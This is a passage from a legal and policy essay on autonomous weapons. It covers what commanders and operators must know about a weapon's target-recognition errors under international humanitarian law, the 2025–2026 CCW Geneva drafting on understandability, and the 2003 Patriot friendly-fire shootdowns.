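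Without such a rule, an operator who trusted the manual in good faith may not be to blame, at least for the first strike. The people who had the figure for snow and left it out, and the commander who never asked about it, are better candidates for blame. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia held that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence about targets, and it would be strange if they had no similar responsibility for information about the weapon that selects those targets. The operator's position changes after the first strike. Article 57 also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military, and an operator who sees a burning snowplough on the screen has reason to doubt the next flag.

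## What must the user know, and at what moment?

A duty to form a reasonable expectation of what a weapon will strike does not specify what a commander must find out first. Much of the detailed work on this comes from SIPRI. In June 2019 it held a workshop with the ICRC in Stockholm, where participants worked through fictional attacks on land, at sea and in the air, varying the weapon, the target and the surroundings. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) concluded from these exercises that probably no single set of precautions would suit every attack.

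The general test they settled on is that the user must have "reasonable certainty about the effects" of the weapon in the place where it will operate. This does not require deep knowledge of the weapon's inner workings, although they add that people without such knowledge may not know what to do when a complex system fails. Users need to understand the weapon, the surroundings and how the two will interact, and the interaction is probably the hardest to foresee. An operator may know that a weapon confuses fuel tankers with missile launchers and that there is a refinery nearby, but not connect the two facts before launch.

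### Three kinds of control, and what each presupposes

Boulanin and colleagues group the ways of limiting an autonomous weapon into controls on its parameters of use, controls on its environment, and controls through human–machine interaction. Each kind of control works only if somebody knows certain things.

Controls on parameters are limits that designers build in or users set before launch. They cover the types of target, the area and duration of the search, the weapon's effects, and fail-safe mechanisms that make the weapon return, switch off or destroy itself when it malfunctions or leaves its area. To choose a target type sensibly, a user must know what else matches the target profile and whether a matching object could stop being a lawful target during the search. Warships and incoming missiles are military by nature, so the user can often assume they will stay lawful targets. A bridge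 is a lawful target only in some circumstances, and a profile cannot capture those circumstances. Boulanin and colleagues are particularly concerned about profiles that cover vehicles used by both soldiers and civilians.

It is harder to know what a weapon will treat as a target when it has a learned component. A commander can look up the transmissions that will trigger a radar-seeking munition such as the Harpy, but nobody can look up everything that a learned recogniser will label "self-propelled gun". Commanders also need to understand the weapon to choose a suitable time limit. Less can go wrong in ten minutes than in ten hours, even if the commander knows nothing about the weapon, but such a commander cannot tell whether ten minutes is short enough.

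Controls on the environment keep civilians and their property away from the weapon. Navies and air forces declare exclusion zones, and armies put up fences and warning signs. Armies fenced and marked their minefields, but this did not protect civilians well enough, and the Ottawa Treaty banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. Users who rely on these measures need to know who is in the area, who might enter it and whether those people will heed the warnings. They must also know how well they can observe the area during the attack and how far the enemy can interfere.

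A learned component adds some unusual items to the survey of an area. Officers already ask about people, roads and buildings when they plan an attack, but the recogniser's error rate may depend on dust, fresh paint or the angle of the sun. Few officers would ask about these without a reason to think they mattered.

Control through human–machine interaction mainly means that somebody watches the weapon and can stop it. Besides time and a working link, this supervisor needs a view of the target that could reveal a mistake. Some interfaces show live video of the target. Others show only a symbol on something like a radar screen, and a symbol marked "gun" doesn't help the supervisor tell whether the label is wrong. The delay between the supervisor's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes. Boulanin and colleagues also warn that a weapon that needs human approval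 for each strike is in effect autonomous if the human approves the machine's calculation without checking it.

They expect most attacks to need all three kinds of control, with more of one making up for less of another. If the enemy can jam the radio link, for instance, users cannot count on supervision and should restrict the targets, area or time more tightly. To decide how tightly, they still need the knowledge of the weapon's errors that a supervisor would have used.

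### Who needs to know what

No one person could collect all of this. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a SIPRI report, trace legally dangerous unpredictability to several sources. The design may be unpredictable in itself, for example because the weapon goes on learning in the field. The developers or buyers may have tested it badly. Or a user may release a predictable weapon somewhere that is not predictable. Different people can prevent each of these, and the two SIPRI reports suggest roughly this division of knowledge:

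| Person | What he or she needs to know | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | What data the recogniser learned from, where it is weak, and which limits users will need to set | During development |
| Legal reviewer | How the weapon performs in each intended setting, how sure the testers are, and what conditions to attach | Before it enters service, and again after important changes |
| Commander | What is in this area, how the weapon behaves there, and how long that forecast will hold | Before activation |
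| Operator | What the weapon is doing, which signs show that the forecast has failed, and how to stop the attack | Until the weapon stops searching |

The reviewer's knowledge is largely statistical. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac ask whether a weapon that fails to identify its target 5% of the time can pass a review, and some practitioners say there is no simple answer. When reviewers approve a weapon only under certain conditions, they pass on part of what they know to the commander through those conditions. Reviewers may also know less than they would like. A state that imports its weapons may have little information beyond the manufacturer's documents, and a software update can make an old review out of date.

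Commanders can also turn to a legal adviser, since Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make such advisers available when necessary. An adviser may not have time to call an engineer during an operation, so Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac want advisers to have technical training beforehand. They suggest that the adviser consider how many civilians are likely to be near the target, the weapon's range, route and navigation, the length of the mission, and what the weapon can attack and by what means. They also suggest asking whether the target could stop being military, and whether changes on the ground would require a new proportionality judgement.

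This list is useful, but it omits what the weapon tends to mistake for a target. The authors cover the limits of target recognition when they discuss legal review, perhaps assuming that the reviewer's findings will reach the adviser. But they also warn that reviewers and advisers may each leave a risk for the other to deal with.

### Does shared knowledge add up?

States disagree about whether one person must be responsible for the decision to use an autonomous weapon. Some hold that the commander who authorises the activation is responsible, because he or she is best placed to judge the circumstances. Others hold that everyone in the chain of command who contributes to the targeting shares the responsibility. Critics say that sharing responsibility leaves nobody fully responsible. Defenders reply that modern armies already work this way, and that it does no harm as long as it is clear who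 decides what and the people in the chain can together foresee the weapon's effects.

There is certainly too much for one person to watch. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who study how people work with robots, for the number of humans needed to run robotic vehicles safely:

N_h = N_v + N_p + 1

Here N_h is the number of humans, N_v the number of vehicles and N_p the number of payloads on them, and the extra person is a safety officer. One armed drone with one payload would therefore need three people. The formula gives the number of people who should be watching, but doesn't specify who combines what they know.

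At least one person has to know the relevant facts together, because some risks are visible only to someone who knows several facts at once. For example, an engineer may know that a recogniser does badly at dusk, an intelligence officer may know that bakery lorries use a certain road at dusk, and the commander may know that the attack will run into the evening. Together they know enough to foresee a strike on a lorry, but none of them foresees it because each knows only one of the facts.

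So an army can spread this knowledge over several people only up to a point. The engineer can keep the test data and the intelligence officer can keep the traffic counts, but whoever decides to release the weapon must know the conclusion that follows from both. Boulanin and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use. Planning software could combine some of the information, perhaps more reliably than a tired commander. The commander would then need to know which facts the software leaves out, which is less to learn but still not trivial.

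### Thirty minutes over a road

Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac recommend that states use concrete scenarios to explore the law's limits, including what a user would need to know to authorise a launch. *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun, 2024) also uses scenarios to identify limits and requirements. The details and numbers in the following scenario are imaginary.

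A loitering munition, such as the Harpy, is a small aircraft that carries a warhead and circles until it finds a target to dive onto. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* notes that some models already use AI, generally computer vision, to help recognise targets. A commander wants to send one over twelve square kilometres of farmland for 30 minutes. Its learned recogniser looks for self-propelled guns (artillery on tracked vehicles), and a reconnaissance drone detected two in a wood an hour ago. A road crosses the area, and a civilian lorry passes about every three minutes. In tests, the recogniser labelled 2% of lorries as guns in daylight and 12% at dusk. Dusk will begin halfway through the flight. An operator will watch by video and can call off a dive.

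Before release, the commander should be able to answer these questions:

1. What will the munition attack, and what does its recogniser confuse with that?
2. Has anybody tested it over ground like this and in this light, and what happened?
3. Which of the things it confuses with guns are in the area now, or could arrive within 30 minutes?
4. How old is the sighting of the guns, and could they have left?
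5. What will change during the flight, such as the light, the traffic or the weather?
6. How far do the warhead's effects reach, and who could be within that distance?
7. What could the enemy do to fool the recogniser or jam the link?
8. What will the munition do if it loses the link, leaves its area or runs out of time?
9. What will the operator see before a strike, and how long will he or she have to stop it?
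10. Would a shorter flight, a smaller area or another weapon do the job with less danger to civilians?

Suppose that the guns have in fact driven off. The munition then goes on searching, and about ten lorries pass, five in daylight and five at dusk. If its mistakes are independent of one another and nobody intervenes, the chance that it attacks a lorry is

1 − 0.98⁵ × 0.88⁵ ≈ 52%

A commander who knew only the daylight figure would expect 18%. One who also knew the dusk figure could cut the flight to 15 minutes, reducing the chance to 10%. Halving the flight removes about four fifths of the risk because the second half is much more dangerous than the first. The age of the sighting also matters a great deal, because the danger to the lorries is smaller if the guns are still in the wood, where the munition may find them before it mistakes a lorry for one.

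After release, the operator has to notice when the commander's answers stop being true. Dusk or smoke may arrive early, a bus may turn onto the road, or the guns' crews may climb out with their hands up. The operator can also learn from the munition's behaviour. If it locks onto something moving along the road, but the drone saw the guns in a wood, the operator has good reason to call off the dive.

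The operator must also watch the link. If a dive lasts twelve seconds and the link delays the picture and the command by four seconds in total, the operator has eight seconds to look and decide. If the delay grows to ten seconds, only two are left, which is hardly enough to look at the target. An operator who knows this can abort the search before the munition finds anything. The commander has to pass the answers on, because an operator who has never heard of the 12% will not realize that dusk matters.

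The commander's assessment is also valid for only a limited time. According to Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, the dominant view is that how far ahead a user may make it depends on the circumstances. The less predictable the place and the more likely civilians are to be present, the closer to the strike the user must make the assessment. The law is less clear about interruptions. A new attack presumably requires a new assessment, while an attack that resumes after a pause may not. If the operator pauses the search while a funeral procession crosses the area and resumes at dusk, one could call it the same attack, but the chance of hitting a lorry has gone up, so it would be sensible to repeat the assessment.

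### Does ignorance excuse?

Suppose the munition flies for the full 30 minutes and kills a lorry driver at dusk. Whether anyone has committed a war crime depends largely on what that person intended and knew. Under Additional Protocol I the person must have acted "wilfully", and the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. Few commanders will deliberately send a munition to attack civilians, so Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac expect most harm of this kind to come from failures to take precautions. These failures are harder to prosecute because the treaties on the conduct of war do not clearly make them war crimes. Under the Rome Statute, however, such a failure can form part of the crime of intentionally attacking civilians.

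A commander who knew the dusk figure and released the munition for 30 minutes anyway took a serious risk with other people's lives. States disagree about whether "wilfully" covers such recklessness. Under the Rome Statute, a defence lawyer could argue that knowing of a 52% chance is not the same as knowing that a death "will occur". Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac report an argument from the legal literature that excluding recklessness leaves users more room to take risks, while including it would encourage precautions.

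A commander who never asked about dusk is in an even better position, at least before a criminal court. *I Plead Ignorance* (2026), an article in *International Law Studies*, argues that the unpredictable and unintuitive behaviour of modern AI gives users more opportunities to stay ignorant of the risks to protected people and objects. Users can remain ignorant even after an incident that harms civilians. After the lorry driver's death, the commander knows that something went wrong, but not that dusk was the reason. Unless the commander asks for an inquiry, a second death the next evening may look like more bad luck. The article models how a user's guilty knowledge changes with notice of an incident and with the choice of whether to inquire.

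Superiors face a stricter standard, under which they can be responsible for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. But this standard applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime, so if the operator and the commander both lacked criminal intent, the general above them may not be liable under it. An operator who saw the lorry and did nothing may also be hard to convict. The lawyer Marta Bo, quoted by Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, points out that the Rome Statute has no general provision on committing crimes by omission. Designers are even harder to convict, since they often finish their work before the conflict begins and seldom mean to harm civilians.

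State responsibility, by contrast, takes into account the combined knowledge of a state's agents. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, writing for SIPRI, say that a state is presumptively responsible for effects that one or more of its agents could reasonably have foreseen, even if nobody did. If the army's own testers recorded the 12%, the state cannot easily defend itself by saying that the commander never heard of it. It could still call the death a true accident, or an unforeseen event beyond its control, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise without records. The three researchers therefore suggest that states discuss keeping an electronic trail of decisions and fitting weapons with recorders for sensor data and communications. Some experts would go further and make states strictly liable, so that nobody would have to prove the harm was foreseeable.

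Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), observe that the policy debate has paid little attention to how people would be held responsible for violations in practice. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, disputes the claim that mistakes by these weapons will always leave some gap in accountability. She seems to be right at least in the lorry driver's case, because the commander could have avoided being ignorant. An army could order its commanders to answer the ten questions in writing before each release. A commander who left the first one blank would have disobeyed an order, and a military court could try him for that without proving any intent to harm civilians. It would also be hard for a commander to plead ignorance after answering that question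 with "lorries, especially at dusk".

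## What do national rules and the Geneva drafts say about operator understanding?

The law of armed conflict only implies a duty to understand weapons. Explicit wording appears in the rules that defence ministries and alliances write for their own forces, and in draft text from the CCW expert group in Geneva that is not yet binding. In both, it matters a lot whether the wording concerns the weapon or the person using it.

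### Rules that armies write for themselves

The best-known rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. The January 2023 version requires the interface between people and an autonomous weapon to be "readily understandable to trained operators", to give feedback on the state of the system, and to provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements concern the display and controls. The loitering munition in the previous section's imaginary scenario could meet them with a sharp picture, a box around the suspected gun and a large abort button, even if its operator did not know that the recogniser mistakes about one lorry in eight for a gun at dusk.

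A less famous part of the directive does require the military services to provide training and doctrine, and to review them periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what a weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. This requirement would cover the problem with dusk.

Britain's Ministry of Defence made "understanding" one of its five ethical principles for AI in 2022. The principle requires relevant individuals to appropriately understand AI-enabled systems and their outputs, and designers to build in ways to support that understanding. The principles do not specify who the relevant individuals are, perhaps because they cover office software as well as weapons. In 2024 the ministry issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that turns the principles into internal instructions.

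NATO's 2021 principles of responsible use are vaguer. They commit the allies to AI applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent", without specifying who should understand them. The Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States launched in 2023, is much more specific. Endorsing states agree that they should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to make sound judgements in context and resist automation bias.

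| Instrument | Does it bind? | Whose understanding? | Of what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Yes, inside the Pentagon | Trained operators, and commanders too in the part on training | The interface; what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do |
| UK principles and JSP 936 | Yes, inside the Ministry of Defence | "Relevant individuals" | AI systems and their outputs |
| NATO principles | Politically | Nobody in particular | AI applications |
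| Political Declaration | Politically | Those who use military AI or approve its use | Its capabilities and limitations |

The binding instruments have force only within the state that issued them. An officer who ignores a directive may be disciplined, and a weapons programme that ignores one may fail its review, but another state cannot complain of a breach, and the ministry that wrote the rule can rewrite it. All four instruments rely on a qualifier such as "readily", "appropriately" or "sufficiently", and none sets a measure. Anyone who wanted to reject a weapon on this wording would first have to decide how much its operator ought to know. The Geneva negotiators had the same difficulty and spent a lot of time on the word "adequately".

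### What the December 2025 draft removed and kept

From 2024 to 2026 the expert group worked on a rolling text, which its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised between rounds of talks. *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (Reaching Critical Will, 2025), an archive run by a disarmament campaign, lists versions from November 2024 and from March, May and September 2025. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists later versions from 18 December 2025 and 5 June 2026, followed by a draft final report of 7 July, revised on 3 September.

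One of the earlier versions called on states to ensure that a weapon's effects are "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". If "to those responsible for their use" applies to all four terms, as it seems to, it would not be enough for an army's engineers to be able to predict and explain the weapon's effects. The people responsible for using it would have to be able to do so themselves.

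The December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dropped that sentence. Under the new wording, states should instead ensure that the effects can be "adequately anticipated and controlled by those responsible for their use". The draft gives examples of how to do this: limiting the types of target, the duration, the area, and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake by itself. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that In den Bosch introduced the changes to observers at an online consultation in January.

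Human Rights Watch quoted the removed sentence and asked the group to restore it, arguing that human control over the use of force is not meaningful without those four characteristics. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argued that adequately understanding a weapon's effects also depends on them.

The objection is stronger for some of the terms than for others. "Anticipated" means much the same as "predictable", and the December wording still specifies who must do the anticipating, so the draft lost little on what a user must foresee before an attack. It lost more on what happens afterwards, since anticipating an effect does not help an investigator find out why the weapon struck a bus. The sentence also no longer mentions reliability, although a user can hardly anticipate what an unreliable weapon will do.

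Several other provisions in the December draft bear on understanding:

- A prohibition covers the use of weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited", as the law requires in the circumstances.
- States should ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. Otherwise, what the operator learned about it in training could be out of date within the hour.
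- States should ensure that the weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood by" two means: testing, and guidance, training and instructions for commanders and operators.
- States should provide understandable interfaces, guidance for personnel, and training in the capabilities and limits of the autonomous functions in the circumstances where they expect to use them.
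- States should take measures against automation bias.

The third of these provisions is easy to misread because "understood by" introduces a list of methods rather than people. The draft never quite specifies who must understand the weapon. The reference to training suggests commanders and operators, while the reference to testing suggests engineers, so a state might claim to have met the provision even if only the engineers understood the weapon.

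Apart from the prohibition, all of this is phrased as "should". The group also attached a warning that no part of the draft had reached consensus until all of it had.

### Four words come back

By July 2026 the terms predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability had all returned to the draft. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August, refers to paragraph 39(c) of the draft report, which required all four in the operation and functioning of these weapons. The ICRC wanted to keep the clause, arguing that it and the prohibition on effects that nobody can anticipate and limit together put into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

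However, the four adjectives Human Rights Watch wanted back had moved from the ways of exercising human control to the measures for the weapon's whole life cycle, next to testing. As France and Israel quoted the clause in September, it concerned the weapon's functions and effects but didn't specify to whom these should be predictable or explainable. The reference to users had apparently not been restored.

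The expert group argued over the clause on 2 September, two days before its mandate ran out. The UN's automatic transcripts of these meetings, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), are not official records. Their wording may be slightly off, but the positions are clear enough.

Some states complained that nobody had defined the terms. Russia said it still did not understand what they meant or how anyone would apply them, and offered to work on definitions. India was willing to discuss "predictable" and "reliable" but had reservations about "explainable" and "traceable". Those two are not terms of the law of armed conflict, and India could not foresee their consequences for weapon design. Israel had similar concerns about both words. The United Arab Emirates accepted the aim that those in charge should understand the system well enough to make informed decisions,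 but saw no agreed technical or legal definition of three of the four terms.

Other states thought that the clause demanded too much certainty. In August, In den Bosch had suggested removing the qualifier "adequately", partly because some delegations found it ambiguous. Türkiye wanted it restored because "absolute predictability is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems". France supported all four concepts but warned that with machine learning, total explainability "may not always be possible or necessary". Australia and Singapore also asked for a qualifier, according to the United Nations transcript for the same afternoon. Including one seems right, because without it a strict reader could conclude that no weapon with a learned component would ever pass, and a lax reader that the drafters did not mean what they wrote.

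The United States went further, objecting to "an abstract requirement to understand the weapon system" because no such norm exists in the law of armed conflict. The replacement text that its delegation read out was milder than this objection. It said states should ensure, as appropriate, that a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "can be understood and used in compliance with" the rules on attack. This is fairly close to the duty of foresight that lawyers derive from those rules. However, the American text would have left testing as the only method, since the delegation considered the clause on training superfluous because other paragraphs already covered the subject.

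Israel also wanted to remove the word "anticipated" from the prohibition. In its view, the law requires attackers to make reasonable efforts to assess the expected damage from the information reasonably available, but does not require that a weapon's effects be *capable* of being anticipated. Unexpected things happen in every war, so the objection has some force against a literal reading, but it is less convincing against the qualified text, which is limited to what the law requires in the circumstances. Attackers who have no idea what will trigger a weapon can't make a reasonable effort to assess the damage.

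### What the four words were for

Pakistan gave the most careful defence of the clause, justifying each term separately. Another paragraph of the draft asked people to judge, from a weapon's anticipated effects, whether using it would be lawful. Pakistan argued that they can do this only if they can anticipate the weapon's behaviour, which requires predictability, and if it behaves that way consistently, which requires reliability. Other paragraphs required individual accountability and effective investigations, which depend on traceability and explainability after an attack. Brazil divided the terms in the same way. The ICRC called them "bridging concepts" between the law and the machine.

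This division matches the two tests that seem to underlie the ICRC's formula of "understood, predicted and explained", one for the user before an attack and one for the state after it. It also suggests that making a weapon "explainable" helps the investigator more than the operator.

Britain proposed nearly the opposite of what India wanted. It suggested dropping "traceable" and keeping "explainable". It pointed out that "traceable", in technical usage, means that the system's life cycle, its data and the logic behind its outputs can be reconstructed, which is close to explainability, and not that a weapon can be traced back to a responsible person. Britain also wanted the clause to say that the system's performance, behaviour and outputs should be explainable to those making decisions about its development and use. Of the amendments proposed that day, this did the most for operators and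 commanders, though it would have covered developers as well.

The next morning In den Bosch circulated a revised draft without "explainable". According to the United Nations transcript, he acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the clause's vocabulary as agreed legal terms or as having a shared interpretation, while many others attached great importance to it. He had tried to reconcile the two positions by clarifying what the concepts required in this context. "Explainable" was an obvious candidate for removal, since India and Israel had objected to it and even France, a supporter, had conceded that full explainability might be unachievable.

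That afternoon, Chile, Pakistan, Peru and Austria all regretted the word's removal, according to the United Nations transcript. Peru wanted it restored if the group was going to start deleting other parts of the clause. Stop Killer Robots said it could not see why the concept had been removed.

How much operators lost depends on what explainability means, and states had never agreed on a definition. A representative of Nottingham University proposed one that day, under which explainability refers to understanding a weapon's inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions of use, which is almost exactly what an operator needs to understand. If explainability instead means a reason for each output, the loss is much smaller, because few operators would have time to read the reasons. The complaint that the terms were vague was reasonable, although some who made it seemed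 more interested in deleting the clause than in defining its terms.

The United States said it would prefer to delete the whole clause, including the three remaining words, although it was willing to work on the concepts. Israel supported deletion. Türkiye pointed out that "adequately" had returned in front of "reliable" but not "predictable". Switzerland asked how anyone could comply with the law, for instance in estimating collateral damage, without being able to predict what a weapon will do. Ireland, Panama and Belgium also wanted to keep the clause in some form. With the deadline about a day away, In den Bosch set the clause aside for further work.

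### From "are understood" to "can be understood"

Another change in the revised draft attracted much less attention. States had been asked to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities, limitations and effects, but now they should ensure only that these "can be understood". In den Bosch called this a small amendment, made because understanding is difficult to ensure.

He is right that no government can guarantee what a soldier understands. But the amendment moves the requirement from the person towards the weapon, so it might be met even if the operator does not understand the weapon but could have. The manual for the invented snowfield drone gave only its average accuracy. If the figure for snow is in a test report that the operator could have requested, somebody could argue that the drone's limitations *can* be understood, even though the operator does not know them.

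The damage is limited as long as the clause on guidance, training and instructions stays in the requirement. A state that handed over the drone with that manual would have trouble calling the instructions appropriate. The clause therefore matters more for operators than the general requirement above it, and the American suggestion to drop the clause as a duplicate is rather risky.

The training it supposedly duplicates appears in the part on responsibility and accountability, together with understandable interfaces and guidance. These measures fared better on 3 September, and nobody objected to understandable interfaces. Russia, supported by India, wanted to change the draft from saying states "should" adopt the measures to saying they are "encouraged to". Switzerland, Ireland and Sweden opposed the change, and Ireland said "should" was already quite a weak word.

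### What the group adopted

The group adopted its final report by consensus on Friday 4 September 2026. In den Bosch presented it the following week to the committee preparing the CCW's Review Conference, a periodic meeting of the convention's members. He described a broad range of measures to reduce risk, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said they all rested on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood", so a requirement about understanding survived, but with the weaker verb.

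He also listed control and human judgement, and measures on responsibility and accountability. The day before the adoption, those measures had included interfaces and training. He did not go through them individually, and he did not mention predictability, reliability or traceability. His summary leaves it unclear whether these provisions survived, and there are reasons not to assume they did. Austria told the same committee that a few delegations had brought in "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had gone. On 3 September the elements ran to paragraph 47. A day later, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye placed the report's recommendations in paragraph 46, so the text had lost at least two paragraphs overnight.

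| Provision | December 2025 | July 2026 | 3 September 2026 | Chair's account of the adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable | Removed | All four restored, in the life-cycle measures | "Explainable" removed, the rest disputed | Not mentioned |
| Understanding of the weapon and its effects | "Are understood" | States to ensure understanding | "Can be understood" | "Can be understood" |
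| Interfaces, guidance and training for accountability | Included | Included | Included, with "should" disputed | Mentions the accountability measures only in general |

Türkiye put on record that the elements in the adopted report create no new legal obligations, and that every "must" reflects only what already binds the state concerned. It also asked that nobody read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data. This could matter for an army that buys its weapons abroad, since its ability to understand them may depend on what the manufacturer will share.

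### The mandate of November 2026

The report recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide how the group should continue. The conference met in November 2026 and told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. It did not decide whether the instrument will have legal force.

The provisions on understanding are currently not binding, so an operator's claim to proper training or an accurate manual still rests on national rules and on what lawyers can derive from the law on attacks. If the instrument is political, these provisions will resemble the Political Declaration's, except that Russia and China, which both welcomed the September report, will have helped negotiate them. If it is a treaty, the negotiators will have to decide whether each "should" becomes a duty. Understandable interfaces look like the easiest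 requirement to agree on, since states have hardly contested the idea, but they are also the easiest to satisfy without any operator understanding the weapon.

Under the consensus rule, the United States or Israel can block a predictability clause, and Pakistan or Brazil can refuse a text without one. "Explainable" could return, since Chile and several others regard the September elements as a starting point. But operators might gain more if the text specified who must understand the weapons' effects. The December 2025 draft called for effects to be anticipated by "those responsible for their use". If those same people also had to be able to *understand* the effects, it would not be enough for only the engineers to understand them. The version that In den Bosch described does not specify who must understand, so a state could argue that its engineers' understanding is enough.

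## What happened when trained crews misunderstood automated weapons?

In 1988, a crew using the American air-defence system Aegis shot down an Iranian airliner with some 290 people aboard. In 2003, trained crews using Patriot, another American air-defence system, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Both systems followed rules written by people and did not rely on machine learning, and engineers could later explain most of what the systems had done in these accidents. If the law required only that a state's engineers understand a weapon, both systems would probably pass.

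### Why Patriot's crews trusted the automatic mode

The US Army's Patriot system uses a ground radar and guided missiles against aircraft and incoming missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley is an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he reports that an engineer at Patriot's main contractor told him the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space.

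Little besides missiles flies at that altitude, and in a nuclear war a few mistaken shots would hardly have mattered. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there may be many friendly aircraft. When the Army fielded it in 1984, it instructed units not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, crews needed that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to handle each step. Anecdotal reports described close calls with friendly aircraft, but nobody shot one down, and the Army left the war confident in the system.

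The Army then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. Hawley warned about this kind of reliance on automation in a 1992 paper, but the warning had no effect. After the 2003 accidents, an Army investigator told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". Hawley therefore has a stake in this account, but the official British and American reviews agree with him that the Army trained crews to trust the system.

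### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft had just begun its descent, and its flight profile met the criteria for such a missile. These criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not only those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado also did not respond to the battery's IFF (identification friend or foe), which sends a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically.

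The crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both airmen.

If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Knowing this would have given them a reason to wait. But their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms, and it had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

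Misunderstanding of Patriot was only one cause of the accident. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. Nobody had loaded the codes for one form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's own IFF had a fault, probably a failed power supply, which its crew didn't know about. Fixing almost any of these problems might have saved the aircraft.

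### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before each shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby. The system could still choose targets, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

The Register (2004) dates the next accident to 2 April 2003. According to Hawley, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare for a shot, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order amounted to permission to fire, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it neared the missile's expected position and found an F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

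This is the clearest of the three cases. Hawley thinks the tactical director either did not know what "ready" would do in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An engineer could have predicted the result with complete confidence and explained it in one sentence. The standby arrangement was a sensible precaution, but it worked only if everyone who could lift it understood what would happen next.

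An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Patriot did its main job well in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. Patriot engaged all nine, eight successfully and the ninth probably successfully. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

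Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, a rate of about 0.005%. But it engaged only 11 times, so about 18% of its engagements brought down a friendly aircraft. The average accuracy of the invented snowfield drone was misleading in the same way. A crew could correctly believe that Patriot almost never endangered a friendly aircraft and still have good reason to doubt the symbol on the screen. The comparison is rough, since the F/A-18 was lost because of a false track and many sorties never came near a battery.

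The board thought the largely automatic mode would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control. The general who asked Hawley for help after the accidents described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley is less hopeful than the board that more oversight and control would help. He thinks a poorly trained crew turns an automated system into a fully automatic one in practice, and he is no longer sure what adequate training for a supervisor would be.

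The Army added oversight of decisions to engage and began teaching crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were not substantially longer and that soldiers still moved on before becoming truly proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, similar mistakes still occurred when events departed from the script.

### The Vincennes

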